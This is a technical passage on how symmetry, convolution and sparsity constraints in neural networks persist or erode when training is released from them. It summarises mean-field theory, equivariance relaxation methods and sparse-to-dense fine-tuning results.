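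After 50 steps of full gradient descent, the layers were about 10⁻⁷ from the equivariant set. With batches of 100 images, they were about 0.005 away after the same number of steps at the same learning rate. The two runs differed in little besides the sampling, so sampling must account for most of the gap. Networks trained with batches of 25 or 100 later settled at a distance of about 0.001, while those trained on single images drifted much further. Under full gradient descent, networks with incompatible filters moved much further from the equivariant set than those with cross-shaped filters, as the theory predicts. So did networks with cross-shaped filters whose matching weights learned at different speeds.

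A second experiment used fully connected networks and four groups of transformations. The free networks trained on augmented data left the symmetric set in every case, but stayed closer to it than those trained on the original data. They tended to leave more slowly for larger groups, whose equivariant layers make up a smaller share of all possible layers (25% for quarter-turns and 0.5% for shifts in both directions). These runs used full-batch gradient descent, so the choice of batches cannot explain the departures. Practical augmentation usually samples transformations instead of averaging over all of them, which leaves some imbalance. Training would amplify that imbalance if the symmetric set were unstable.

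### From a list of neurons to a distribution

The mean-field limit gives a theory that includes SGD, at the price of simpler networks. It starts from a network that averages the outputs of N neurons:

f(x) = (1/N) [φ(x; θ₁) + … + φ(x; θ_N)],

where θᵢ contains all the incoming and outgoing weights of neuron i, and φ is the function that every neuron computes from its own weights. The order of the neurons doesn't matter, so a histogram showing how many neurons have which weights describes the network completely.

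For a network with one output y and half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for neuron i is 1/N times the expected value of (f(x) − y) ∇φ(x; θᵢ). Theorists multiply the learning rate by N to cancel the factor 1/N. Under gradient flow, each neuron then moves with velocity

v(θᵢ) = −E[(f(x) − y) ∇φ(x; θᵢ)].

The other neurons affect this velocity only through the network's output f(x). Two neurons with the same weights therefore move together, and we can calculate how the histogram moves without tracking individual neurons.

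As N grows, the histogram approaches a continuous distribution μ, and the velocity carries μ along as a current carries dye. The equation for its motion is

∂μ/∂t = −div(μ v),

which says that the density at a point changes only as neurons flow in or out. Mathematicians call this a Wasserstein gradient flow. The network's output is linear in μ, so a convex loss on the outputs is also convex as a function of μ, even though it isn't convex as a function of the individual weights.

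Earlier work established that SGD follows this flow for large N, provided that the neurons start as independent draws from one distribution, the function φ is regular enough, and the step size shrinks suitably as N grows. If the step size is proportional to 1/N, for example, training for a fixed time T takes about NT steps, each with a random error of order 1/N. Independent errors partly cancel, so their sum is of order √(NT)/N = √(T/N), which vanishes as N grows.

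### Symmetric neurons and symmetric populations

*Symmetries in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Maass Martínez and Fontbona, 2024) distinguishes two ways a distribution of neurons can be symmetric. A network can have N units, each a copy of the robot's four-weight layer with its own matrix, followed by a nonlinear function. Its output is the average over the units.

The distribution is strongly invariant if every unit is symmetric, meaning its matrix has rows (a, b) and (b, a), where a and b can differ between units. This is the usual equivariant architecture. The distribution is weakly invariant if transforming every unit leaves the distribution unchanged. For example, half of the units could have the matrix that the robot's layer reached after its lopsided step, with rows (1.4, 0) and (0.2, 1), and the other half its mirror image, with rows (1, 0.2) and (0, 1.4). No single unit is symmetric,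 but the asymmetries in each mirrored pair cancel, so the network is exactly equivariant.

Strong invariance implies weak invariance, and weak invariance is enough for equivariant outputs. In the example, every unit's matrix lies 0.32 from the constraint set, but the outputs show no violation. Drawing all the weights independently from the same normal distribution also gives a weakly invariant distribution. Even before training, an ordinary randomly initialized network therefore approaches equivariance as its width increases.

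This also affects how to repair a network that has lost its symmetry. Maass Martínez and Fontbona show that, if the inputs are distributed symmetrically, keeping every unit and adding its mirror image gives the closest equivariant function. The more obvious method, replacing each unit's matrix with its symmetric average, gives the same result for linear units but rarely otherwise.

### What the mean-field flow preserves

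Maass Martínez and Fontbona prove that a weakly invariant distribution stays weakly invariant under the flow if the data are symmetric. For the robot, symmetric data means that mirrored situations are equally likely and have mirrored targets. They show that, with such data, the flow's mirror image solves the same equation of motion from the same starting distribution. The equation has only one solution for each start, so the flow equals its mirror image at almost every moment. Karl Hajjar and Lénaïc Chizat had proved a narrower version for wide two-layer ReLU networks and targets with a single orthogonal symmetry.

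Training on augmented data from a weakly invariant start follows exactly the same flow as feature averaging, which averages the network's outputs over all transformations. If the data is already symmetric, plain training follows this flow too, so neither technique provides any benefit in this limit.

A strongly invariant distribution also remains strongly invariant, even though every weight can change freely. The proof compares the path of a single neuron with the path's mirror image. Both start from the same point and obey the same equation, whose solution is again unique, so the two paths coincide and the neuron stays symmetric. From such a start, a network with the constraint built into its code follows the same flow as the unconstrained network.

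These theorems cover shallow networks and ensembles of N deeper networks of fixed size that train together on their averaged output. The loss must be convex and smooth, and it must not change when the prediction and target are transformed together. The function φ must be bounded, differentiable, and equivariant when its input and weights are transformed together. This excludes ReLU, and Maass Martínez and Fontbona call the requirement very restrictive in practice.

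Strong invariance also requires that any noise added to the weights respect the symmetry. Independent noise on every weight immediately spreads the neurons over the whole weight space, so they cannot stay in the smaller set of symmetric weights. Weak invariance survives because the noise spreads neurons and their mirror images equally. With this noise and a suitable penalty on large weights, the training objective has a unique minimum, which is weakly invariant. Under further technical assumptions, the flow reaches this minimum from almost any start, so training can make the population of neurons symmetric as a whole even if it starts out asymmetric.

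### A symmetry that blocks learning

Preserving strong invariance can be harmful. In a counterexample by Maass Martínez and Fontbona, the inputs are points in a disc, the target is the squared distance from the centre, and the symmetries are quarter-turns. The data are symmetric because rotating the disc doesn't change the target. Each neuron computes w tanh(a · x + b), where a is its pair of incoming weights.

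A neuron is symmetric here only if a stays the same under every quarter-turn. Two quarter-turns change a into −a, so a must be zero, and the neuron's output no longer depends on the input. A strongly invariant network can therefore only output a constant, and its lowest possible squared error is the variance of the target. A free network with enough neurons can approximate the target as closely as desired.

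The preservation theorem implies that, in the mean-field limit, free training from a strongly invariant start never reaches that better solution. The gradient with respect to a contains the average of the input x times the error. A constant network has the same error at all four rotations of a point, and the four rotated inputs add up to zero, so the gradient is zero.

This does not contradict Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach's 2018 result that, for certain networks, if the mean-field flow converges, it converges to a global minimum. Their theorem requires the support of the starting distribution, the region of weight space that contains neurons, to be spread widely enough, and the proof shows that the flow preserves this spread at all finite times. In the counterexample, all the neurons start with a = 0, so the starting distribution lacks this spread.

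Many architectures avoid the problem because their symmetric neurons can still express every symmetric function of interest. Maass Martínez and Fontbona cite convolutional networks and the permutation-symmetric Deep Sets as examples. They prove that, for such architectures, the best strongly invariant network does as well under squared error as the best network with free weights.

### Students of a symmetric teacher

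To see how large N must be, Maass Martínez and Fontbona trained student networks to imitate a fixed teacher. Each student had N units like the robot's layer, with N between 5 and 5,000 and a sigmoidal function applied to each output. They used two teachers. One was an arbitrary teacher made from five fixed matrices, which gave asymmetric data. The other added the matrices' mirror images, which made it weakly invariant and its data symmetric. Each student trained for 20N steps, so the largest took 100,000, with batches of 20 examples and a step size of 50/N. They ran every experiment ten times.

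Students that started strongly invariant and trained freely on the symmetric teacher departed from strong invariance when the width N was small, but stayed closer to it as N grew, consistent with the theorem. With the arbitrary teacher, freely trained students readily departed from strong invariance even at large N, because breaking the symmetry let them imitate the teacher better. Students trained with augmentation or feature averaging stayed strongly invariant at almost every width, even with the arbitrary teacher.

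Students with ordinary random initialization came closer to weak invariance as N grew. If the teacher was symmetric, all three training methods also ended with nearly the same weight distribution at large N.

Maass Martínez and Fontbona suggest using this behaviour to discover a suitable architecture. They would start all the units at zero, train them freely, and check whether they have left the starting set. If so, they would enlarge the set in the direction the units left and train again from there. In the small example, the students left a one-dimensional subset of the symmetric matrices but stayed within the full two-dimensional set. The procedure is not yet guaranteed to work in general.

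### Why small networks lose the symmetry

Maass Martínez and Fontbona say that strong invariance is preserved only at large N, and they see no intuitive reason for a free student to keep the symmetry if breaking it would help it imitate its teacher. The formula of Nordenfors and colleagues gives a reason. With symmetric data, R and R_aug are the same function, so the expected gradient at a symmetric point is also symmetric. Exact gradient descent would therefore preserve strong invariance at every width.

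The departures from symmetry at small N must therefore come from random sampling, and the training results confirm this. Feature averaging makes the loss mirror-symmetric on each example, so every batch is balanced, and students trained this way stayed symmetric at almost every width. The free students' data was symmetric only on average, so their batches were unbalanced, and the small students drifted away from symmetry.

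Large N helps in this experiment mainly because it comes with smaller steps. The robot's single layer shows the same effect without any change in width. Suppose each step uses either the left-hand example or its mirror image, with equal probability. With a learning rate of 0.01, the typical distance from the constraint set after 200 steps is about 0.08. If we cut the rate to 0.0001 and take 20,000 steps, the layer makes the same progress on the task, but the distance falls to about 0.008, in proportion to the square root of the learning rate.

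A wide network trained with large steps would lose this protection. A network that trains for a long time near an unstable symmetric set might also lose it, since the limit theorem fixes the training time before N grows. If asymmetries start at a size of about 1/√N and grow as e^(λt), they become large after a time of about ln(N)/(2λ). Going from 50 to 5,000 neurons delays this by only 2.3/λ, the time an asymmetry takes to grow tenfold.

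The table shows what happens to a network that starts exactly symmetric when the data are also symmetric. At finite width, a weakly invariant initialization is one whose neurons come in mirrored pairs.

| Training on symmetric data | Every neuron symmetric | Only the population symmetric |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient, any width | kept | kept |
| Random batches, finite width | drifts, less with smaller steps | drifts, less with smaller steps |
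| Random batches, mean-field limit | kept | kept |
| Independent noise on every weight, mean-field limit | lost at once | kept |

### Ensembles of separately trained networks

Mirrored errors can also cancel between whole networks. Suppose we train many networks on fully augmented data, each from its own random initialization, and average their outputs. If the initial distribution is symmetric, every initialization is as likely as its mirror image. Gradient descent from the mirrored initialization follows the mirrored path, because mirroring the weights doesn't change the augmented loss. The expected output over all initializations is therefore equivariant throughout training, even if no single network is. This argument works at any depth and width.

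Jan Gerken and Pan Kessel studied this effect in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (2024), using a theory based on the limit of infinitely wide networks. A real ensemble only approximates the expected output, and its error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of networks.

Fine-tuning usually removes the condition that makes this work. If all the members of an ensemble start from the same pre-trained network, their initial weights are not symmetrically distributed unless that network is already symmetric. Averaging the members would reduce the random differences that arise during fine-tuning, but not an asymmetry they all started with.

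### Conserved quantities that come from the data

In the results so far, symmetric data keep a network symmetric only if it starts out symmetric. Gallev, Shahverdi and Flinth (2026), in *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks*, asked whether such data also make gradient flow conserve more quantities in other networks than it conserves on any data.

The answer depends on the loss. For a finite group of transformations and a loss that depends only on the product of prediction and label, such as the logistic loss, symmetric data provably create no new conserved quantities at typical weights. The theorem excludes weights at which the network is already equivariant, or nearly so in a certain algebraic sense. It also requires the loss to be an analytic function that is not a polynomial, because the power series of such a function has infinitely many terms, and averaging over a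 finite group cannot remove any direction of movement from all of them. The theorem doesn't apply to the usual loss for language models, cross-entropy over many possible outputs, because that loss is not a function of the product of prediction and label.

Squared error contains only first and second powers, so averaging can simplify it much more. Take a linear model with three weights and data that stay the same when the three inputs move round in a cycle. Split the weights into their common average and the remainder u, which measures the asymmetry. Under gradient flow,

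du/dt = −2βu,

where β depends on the data and is positive unless every example has three equal inputs. The asymmetry shrinks without changing direction, so the ratio

(w₁ − w₂)/(w₁ + w₂ − 2w₃)

stays constant. For example, weights of (4, 1, 1) have a ratio of 1, and so do weights of (3, 1.5, 1.5), at which half of the asymmetry has gone. In this model, unlike the one with the saddle, balanced data restore a lost symmetry.

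Gallev and colleagues extend the result to some networks whose inputs and weights have separable roles, including an attention layer without softmax. If the data are symmetric under all rotations of the input features, the columns of the layer's query, key and value matrices span the same space throughout training. In a test with eight features, they approximated this symmetry by augmenting the data with 4,096 random rotations and their negatives. The space moved slightly under gradient descent, but by several orders of magnitude less than without augmentation.

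Regularisation can also make the symmetric set attract nearby weights under augmented training, according to a 2025 result by Nordenfors and Flinth that Gallev and colleagues cite. Weight decay has much the same effect for the mirrors in the last section.

### Deep networks of practical width

None of these theorems covers a single deep network trained with SGD at a realistic width. The finite-width theory applies to networks of any depth but requires exact gradients, and it doesn't guarantee that the symmetric set is stable. The mean-field theory allows random batches, but only for shallow networks and for ensembles with a growing number of fixed-size members. It also gives no rate of convergence, and Maass Martínez and Fontbona leave open how quickly the different training methods approach the limit. We therefore cannot calculate for how many steps a network with, say, 4,000 neurons per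 layer would stay within a given distance of its constraint set.

For a small group, an engineer can avoid most of the uncertainty by putting every transformed copy of an example into the same batch. If the architecture is compatible and matching weights learn at the same speed, each gradient step preserves the symmetry in a network of any depth and width, apart from rounding errors. With four quarter-turns, each step takes about four times as much computation, and the method quickly becomes impractical for large groups. For continuous rotations, it can only be done approximately.

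Most fine-tuning data are not balanced in this way. Photo collections, for example, contain far more upright faces than upside-down ones, so the expected gradient itself has an asymmetric part, which a wider network or smaller training steps would not average away.

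## What happens when a convolutional or symmetric network is released from its constraint?

Convolution is the classic example of a constraint that researchers have lifted partway through training. Photographs match its symmetry only roughly, since the sky is usually at the top, and part of the constraint is not a symmetry. We can therefore conclude little from the theory of balanced data and have to rely on experiments.

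### A convolution as a fully connected layer

A fully connected layer has a weight from every input to every output. A convolution is a fully connected layer with two constraints. Locality sets each output's weights to zero outside a small patch of the input, and weight sharing uses the same patch of weights, called the filter, at every position.

d'Ascoli and colleagues (2019) illustrate the constraints on a convolutional layer with a 4 × 4 pixel image and a 3 × 3 filter. The filter fits into the image in four positions, so the layer has four outputs, and a fully connected layer with the same inputs and outputs has 16 × 4 = 64 weights. Locality leaves nine weights for each output, 36 in all, and weight sharing reduces these to nine independent weights. Both constraints are linear equations, so the constraint set is a nine-dimensional subspace of the 64-dimensional weight space.

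Relaxing the constraint means copying the nine numbers into their 36 places, writing zeros into the other 28, and letting training change all 64. The new layer starts out computing the same function, but no weight-space symmetry keeps its zeros at zero, just as none does for any single missing connection. Training on shifted copies of every picture wouldn't keep them there either, because it only pushes the network toward treating all positions alike, which it can do even when each output depends on the whole picture.

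In *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, Neyshabur (2020) reports that locality matters much more than weight sharing for accuracy. Neyshabur trained three versions of a deep network from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, for 400 passes through the data. The version with both constraints reached 88.8% test accuracy, the one with only locality 86.1%, and the one with neither 64.8%.

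### The release experiment of 2019

The fully connected copy of a convolutional network can take up several orders of magnitude more memory than the original, so d'Ascoli and colleagues started with a small convolutional network, which had three convolutional layers with 64 channels each and a fully connected output layer. They trained it on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, using SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 250 images, without momentum, weight decay or augmentation.

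They saved copies of the network during training, starting with the untrained one. They rewrote each copy as a fully connected network and trained it for another 100 epochs with every weight free and a learning rate of 0.01. For comparison, they trained an ordinary fully connected network of the same shape from a standard random start. The last column of the table gives the share of the weights' norm in off-local weights, which the locality constraint would set to zero.

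| Network | Test accuracy | Off-local share |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional throughout | about 72% | 0 |
| Released before any training | 62.5% | highest of the released networks, at most 8% |
| Released around epoch 20 | slightly above the convolutional network | lower |
| Released at the end | same as the convolutional network | lowest |
| Ordinary fully connected | 55% or 57.5% | about 97% |

The paper gives the ordinary network's accuracy as about 55% in the description of the method but 57.5% in the results. Starting from an untrained convolutional network therefore raises accuracy by somewhere between 5 and 7.5 percentage points. One caption also names CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, where the text names CIFAR-10, which has 10. An accuracy of 72% is much more plausible on CIFAR-10 for such a small network.

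After release, the training loss kept falling towards zero and test accuracy kept rising, whatever stage of training the copy came from. The gain from release around epoch 20 suggests that the constraint is most useful early in training, when it steers the network towards good solutions, and that the network can later find better solutions than the constraint allows.

### Attraction or immobility?

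d'Ascoli and colleagues interpret the low off-local shares as evidence that the architectural bias persists under SGD. But the weights may also have stayed close to the constraint set because they had little opportunity to leave it.

The contrast with 97% partly reflects where the networks started. The released networks started at 0 and ended below 8%. The ordinary network probably started near 97% and stayed there, because nearly all the connections in a fully connected network are off-local and random weights give roughly that share before any training. Its weights looked so similar before and after training that d'Ascoli and colleagues had to subtract one set from the other to show what it had learned.

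The weights also moved in smaller steps after release, because the learning rate fell tenfold and the weights were no longer shared. A shared weight is updated using the sum of the gradients from every position of the filter, about 1,000 in the first layer, while a free copy receives only the gradient from its own position. (The robot's layer learned twice as fast with tied weights for the same reason.) d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which learning rate would be fair. The accuracies followed the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with Adam, which largely evens out differences in gradient size, and when they used AlexNet, a larger convolutional network, trained with SGD on CIFAR-100.

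Another reason the networks released late changed little is that they already fitted the training pictures almost perfectly. Their errors and gradients were therefore small, and the free phase used the same pictures. Fine-tuning on new data would produce new errors, and this experiment doesn't show how far the weights would then move.

Leaving out weight decay probably helped to preserve locality too. Suppose two neighbouring pixels, one just inside the filter's patch and the other just outside, always have the value 1, and the output should be 1. Weights of 1 and 0 give this output with a sum of squares of 1, while weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give it with a sum of squares of 0.5. Weight decay penalises the sum of squares, so it favours spreading weight beyond the patch when neighbouring pixels have similar values, as they usually do in photographs.

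Off-local weights can have a large effect on the output even when they make up a small share of the norm. For example, an output computed from a 32-by-32-pixel picture might have nine local weights of equal size and 1,015 smaller off-local weights, also of equal size. If the off-local weights make up 8% of the norm, each is less than 1% as large as a local weight. But if all pixels are equally strong and each has the same sign as its weight, the off-local weights together contribute 85% as much to the output as the local ones.

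### What the released weights learned

The off-local weights learned to match whole pictures. In networks released after some training, d'Ascoli and colleagues found clear silhouettes of objects in the first layer's off-local weights, sharpest in a network released at epoch 13. Such templates would be a poor way to recognise varied pictures on their own, and the off-local weights were useless for classification when the local weights were removed. But they complemented the local filters and raised accuracy considerably if the network was released early enough.

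The evidence about weight sharing is weaker. d'Ascoli and colleagues report that the filters hardly changed after release and conclude that weight sharing was almost conserved, but they base this on heat maps and give no measure of how far the copies of a filter drifted apart. The colours show the logarithm of each weight's size over several orders of magnitude, so a 10% change in a weight would be nearly invisible.

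They also suggest that accuracy drops towards that of an ordinary network beyond a critical distance from the constraint set. However, the released networks that moved furthest also had the least convolutional training, so their lower accuracy may not be due to distance. Mixing the weights of the convolutional solution and the released network gives better evidence that the region around the constraint set is favourable. The mixed networks had higher test accuracy than either original, even though their training loss was usually higher.

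### Attention layers that start as convolutions

Later work made release practical for large networks by replacing convolutions with attention. An attention layer has several heads, each with its own pattern of influence between parts of the picture. Nine heads can reproduce a 3 by 3 filter if each attends to one position in it. In *ConViT*, d'Ascoli and colleagues gave every head a trainable gate λ that mixes two kinds of attention:

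attention = σ(λ) × (attention by position) + (1 − σ(λ)) × (attention by content),

where σ(λ) = 1/(1 + e^(−λ)) lies between 0 and 1. They started all the gates at λ = 1, which gives position a weight of 0.73, because a much larger value might leave the heads stuck. The slope of σ, which multiplies the gate's gradient, is 0.20 at λ = 1 but only about 0.00005 at λ = 10. A designer can thus make a structure in the starting weights last longer just by choosing a gate that responds weakly to training.

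Ten of the network's twelve layers started this way. After 300 epochs on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, layers 6 to 10 made almost no use of position, while some heads in layers 1 to 5 still relied on it. DeiT, an ordinary vision transformer used for comparison, became more local on its own in the first few epochs, and its lower layers stayed that way. Training on photographs therefore seems to favour locality in the lower layers whether or not the network starts with it.

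Convolutional initialization helped most when data were scarce. With a tenth of the training images, a larger ConViT reached 59.7% accuracy, compared with 47.8% for a DeiT of similar size. Without the convolutional initialization, ConViT's accuracy was 2.8 points lower. On the full data set, the initialization added only 0.8 points. Much of the advantage over DeiT came from the gated layers themselves.

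In *Transformed CNNs*, d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to trained convolutions. They rewrote the last stage of several ImageNet networks as gated attention and fine-tuned the networks for 50 epochs. To help the attention heads stop acting as convolutions, they used a learning rate of 0.1 for the gates and at most 0.0001 for everything else. They also set each head's initial gate and focus so that the attention only approximated the original convolutions, because heads that copied them exactly might have kept acting as convolutions.

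In the network they examined most closely, the later attention layers mostly switched to relying on content. The first attention layer moved towards relying almost entirely on position, although its heads on average came to cover a wider area. Its gates had the same high learning rate as those in the later layers, so a low learning rate can't explain its continued reliance on position, and training must have favoured it.

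After the constraint was released, accuracy dropped during the first five epochs, while the learning rate was rising, and then recovered to a higher level. Lower learning rates made the drop smaller but the recovery slower. The fine-tuning also used larger images than the original training, which could itself raise accuracy. One network improved from 78.8% to 81.0%, but it reached 80.4% when fine-tuned in the same way without attention, so release accounts for only 0.6 percentage points of the gain.

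The best time to release the network was again partway through training. Over 400 epochs, a ResNet-50 reached 79.0% accuracy as a pure convolutional network and 80.0% with attention from the start. Releasing it at epoch 100 gave 80.4%, and at epoch 300 gave 79.3%.

### Loosening a symmetry during training

Researchers have also applied this idea to networks that are equivariant to rotations and other transformations. A strict constraint can trap training in a poor solution even when the data are perfectly symmetric, as Xie and Smidt showed with a small network. Several methods therefore loosen the constraint during training and restore it at the end.

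*Improving Equivariant Model Training via Constraint Relaxation* (2024) adds an unconstrained linear layer to each equivariant layer and penalizes the added layer's size and how much it violates the symmetry. A schedule controls the strength of the added layers and sets it to zero after training, which leaves the original architecture and number of parameters.

Manolache, Chamon and Niepert (2025), in *Learning (Approximately) Equivariant Networks via Constrained Optimization*, replace the fixed schedule with a rule that responds to the task. Each layer computes

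equivariant part + γ × free part,

with γ = 1 at the start. A second number grows for as long as γ stays positive and pushes it down ever harder. If the data are symmetric, γ can approach zero with little loss of accuracy. If they are not, the task's gradient keeps pushing back, so γ oscillates or needs a permanent push to stay near zero. Manolache and colleagues treat either outcome as a sign that the data lack the assumed symmetry, and use a looser constraint in such cases.

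They also prove a limit on how much removing the free parts can change the output. For four layers that never increase distances or the size of their inputs, with every γ at most 0.01, the change is at most about 4% of the input's size. If the layers can double distances, the limit is eight times higher. A small γ therefore guarantees less in a deep network whose layers increase distances.

### Do layers return to symmetry when their data are symmetric?

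In *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation*, Pertigkiozoglou, Petrache and colleagues (2026) also use layers that combine an equivariant part with free parts, but they set the strength α of each free part from a running measurement of the data's asymmetry. They claim that a layer returns to equivariance if its data are fully symmetric and can stay asymmetric otherwise, without anyone specifying which layers should be equivariant.

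For the robot, the measurement could be the left reading minus the right, minus the same difference for the mirrored example. An obstacle on the left, with readings (1, 0), gives 1 − (−1) = 2, and one on the right gives −2. With balanced data, the average is 0, so α goes to 0 and the free part drops out. If three quarters of the obstacles are on the left, the average is 1, and the free part can stay active. In the actual method, a small network learns what to measure, and its input includes both the target and the layer's input.

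Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues prove that, with a single running measurement, the final strength satisfies

|α| ≤ 2B × W,

where B limits how steeply the learned measurement can vary, and W is the distance between the data distribution and its symmetrised version. The proof requires the measurement and the distribution of each layer's inputs to settle down, which they encourage with a learning rate that falls to zero. The result concerns α, not the weights of the free part, which may remain as lopsided as before while a factor near zero suppresses them.

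They tested the method on ModelNet40, a set of 3D objects in 40 categories, using a rotation-equivariant network that reads 300 points from each object. The objects were randomly rotated in one version of the data and in a standard pose in the other.

| Treatment of the constraint | Accuracy, rotated objects | Accuracy, aligned objects |
|---|---|---|
| Strict throughout | 68% | 68% |
| Loosened on a schedule, then restored | 72% | 67% |
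| Free parts trained without any control | 77% | 89% |
| Strength set by measured asymmetry | 80% | 90% |

The strengths of the free linear terms fell close to zero in every layer on rotated objects, but not in some layers on aligned objects. Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues removed every free term with a strength below 0.01, which left 2 million active parameters for the rotated data and 4.5 million for the aligned data. This supports the claim, but a rule designed to restore symmetry produced the result, so it doesn't show that ordinary gradient descent would also restore it.

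Michaeli, Maron and Soudry (2026) come closer to that question with an ablation in *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation*. They break the symmetry of an equivariant network by adding to its input a fixed signal that does not rotate with the object. Normally a schedule and a penalty reduce the signal to zero. In one test on randomly rotated objects, they used neither and let ordinary training adjust the signal's scale, a single number. The trained network's accuracy was 79.8% with the signal and 79.7% without it, so it had practically stopped depending on the signal.

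With the scale fixed, the same network reached only 35.6% accuracy, which fell to 4.5% when the signal was removed. A second architecture reached 88.8% with a fixed scale but dropped to 74.1% without the signal. In principle, that network could have learned to ignore the signal by adjusting its other weights. Symmetric data alone apparently did not make it do so, but adding one trainable number that controlled the whole violation did. These tests measured accuracy rather than equivariance itself, so some violation may have remained in the outputs.

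Jeong, Jang and Kim (2026) provide independent evidence that the data's symmetry matters in *Asymmetry Tunneling Beyond Adaptive Equivariance Relaxation*. They added an unconstrained path alongside a strictly equivariant network and reduced the path's strength as the loss fell, without measuring the data's symmetry. In a simulation of charged particles, where rotational symmetry holds exactly, the path's contribution ended at 0.8% of the size of the equivariant part. For recordings of people walking and running, it ended at 12% and 35%, because the path's output grew enough to offset the reduction. The results were less clear for forecasts of pedestrians' movements, where the contribution was between 6% and 10% in four of the five scenes and almost zero in the fifth, and accuracy improved in some scenes but worsened in others.

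### Why some methods restore exact equivariance

A network that keeps its asymmetry can fail badly on inputs in unfamiliar orientations. Michaeli and colleagues compared versions of Rapidash, a network for classifying three-dimensional objects. On objects in the standard pose, the version that used information about each object's orientation reached 88.0% accuracy, and the strictly equivariant version reached 83.7%. When they rotated the test objects without supplying the new orientation, the first version fell to 14.8%, while the strict version stayed at 83.6%. A version with their temporary signal, which they removed by the end of training, scored 84.6% on both tests.

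The difference was much smaller for an image classifier designed to ignore shifts. The classifier scored 71.4% on ImageNet and 70.3% on shifted pictures with the signal, and 71.1% on both without it. Removing the signal restored the symmetry, lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 0.3 points, and kept most of the improvement over the strict network's 70.6%.

On strongly asymmetric data, restoring exact symmetry loses most of the benefit of relaxing it. For the recordings of people running, Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues list a forecasting error of 33.9 for the strict network and 32.6 for the method of Manolache and colleagues with exact symmetry restored. The error of the latter method was 23.8 when it stayed only approximately equivariant, and Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues' own method had an error of 22.6. Whether to restore symmetry depends on whether the network will receive inputs as asymmetric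 as its training data or needs to handle every orientation equally well.

Other methods aim for approximate equivariance from the start. *Relaxed Equivariance via Multitask Learning* (2024) adds a weighted penalty for violations of equivariance to the loss of an unconstrained network. *Approximate Equivariance via Projection-based Regularisation* (2026) uses a penalty based on a projection onto the equivariant weights. Rahman, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees*, object that neither penalties nor augmentation guarantees a particular level of equivariance after training. A penalty also acts only while it is part of the loss, so later fine-tuning without it can undo its effect.

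Rahman and colleagues instead write a loose constraint into the code, computing each layer's weights as w = Bθ, where θ is trained freely and B is a fixed projection. B removes the directions in which a small transformation would change the output most. A cut-off b determines how many directions remain, from only the exactly equivariant ones to all of them. For image rotations, they prove that the relative violation of equivariance in a layer with a single output is at most πb, plus an approximation error that b does not control.

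They added such layers to pre-trained image models and fine-tuned them on ImageNet. For a standard vision transformer, accuracy rose from 81.7% to 82.3%, and the measured change in its predictions fell by more than half when images were rotated by up to 30 degrees. Since every update to θ passes through B, the weights stay in the permitted subspace during further fine-tuning on any data, and the layer's bound still holds. If the model's owner merges B into the weights and trains w directly, the bound is no longer guaranteed.

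## Does sparsity survive dense training?

Researchers call a network sparse in any of three cases: some of its weights are exactly zero, which effectively removes those connections; a few of its weights are much larger than the rest; or only a few of its neurons are active for any one input, whatever its weights. Unconstrained training can destroy one of these properties and leave another in place.

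Suppose the robot's designer removes the two crosswise connections and trains the layer on the balanced pair of examples until both same-side weights reach 3. If the designer then restores the crosswise connections with weights of zero, the layer still outputs (3, 0) instead of (3, 1) for an obstacle on the left. One training step at a learning rate of 0.2 therefore moves both crosswise weights to 0.1, and further steps take them to 1. The exact zeros disappear after the first step, but the pattern of large weights survives because the same-side weights are still the two largest in the final matrix.

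### What lifting a mask does

Programmers usually remove connections with a mask, a grid of ones and zeros the same shape as the weights. The program multiplies each weight by its mask entry before using it. A weight with a mask entry of zero has no effect on the output and receives no gradient, so the code enforces the constraint. Replacing all the mask's zeros with ones lifts it. If the revived weights start at zero, the network still computes the same function, but the constraint is now present only in the starting weights. As shown earlier, gradient descent preserves the zeros of a dead neuron but not the zero of a single connection between active neurons.

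Weight decay cannot hold the zeros in place either. Near zero, the loss depends on a revived weight w roughly as gw + ½hw², where g is the gradient at zero and h is a positive curvature. Weight decay adds γw², which moves the minimum to

w = −g/(h + 2γ).

This is closer to zero than before, but it is exactly zero only if g is. A penalty of λ|w| has the same slope however small w becomes, so it puts the minimum at exactly zero whenever |g| is at most λ. Weight decay is much more common in fine-tuning than this penalty, so we should expect nearly all the exact zeros to disappear. Reinforcement learning may be an exception because it often changes only a small share of the weights, as discussed later.

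### Sparse pre-training followed by dense fine-tuning

In *SPDF*, Thangarasa, Gupta and colleagues (2023) used sparsity to reduce the compute needed for pre-training, then let all the weights train during fine-tuning so that the zeros would disappear. They randomly removed 50% or 75% of the weights from every attention and feed-forward matrix in GPT models with 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They then pre-trained the models from scratch on general text, keeping the same mask throughout. For fine-tuning, they lifted the mask and started the previously masked weights at zero, which worked at least as well as starting them at random values.

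Three of the four fine-tuning tasks involved turning structured data into sentences: restaurant details in E2E, facts about various subjects in WebNLG, and tables in DART. Thangarasa and colleagues scored these with BLEU, which measures overlap with reference texts on a scale of 0 to 100. They scored the fourth task, summarising finance articles, with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better.

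| Model | Weights removed in pre-training | E2E, BLEU | WebNLG, BLEU | DART, BLEU | Summaries, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | none | 67.5 | 63.4 | 46.3 | 13.4 |
| 125 million | 50% | 67.4 | 63.1 | 45.7 | 15.1 |
| 125 million | 75% | 66.5 | 62.6 | 45.0 | 17.1 |
| 1.3 billion | none | 68.1 | 63.6 | 47.7 | 8.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 50% | 68.0 | 63.5 | 47.1 | 9.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 75% | 67.7 | 63.1 | 47.0 | 11.0 |

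On WebNLG, the small model with 75% of its weights removed finished 1.48 points behind the dense model when the mask stayed on during fine-tuning, and 0.78 points behind after dense fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. Dense fine-tuning therefore closed almost half of the gap.

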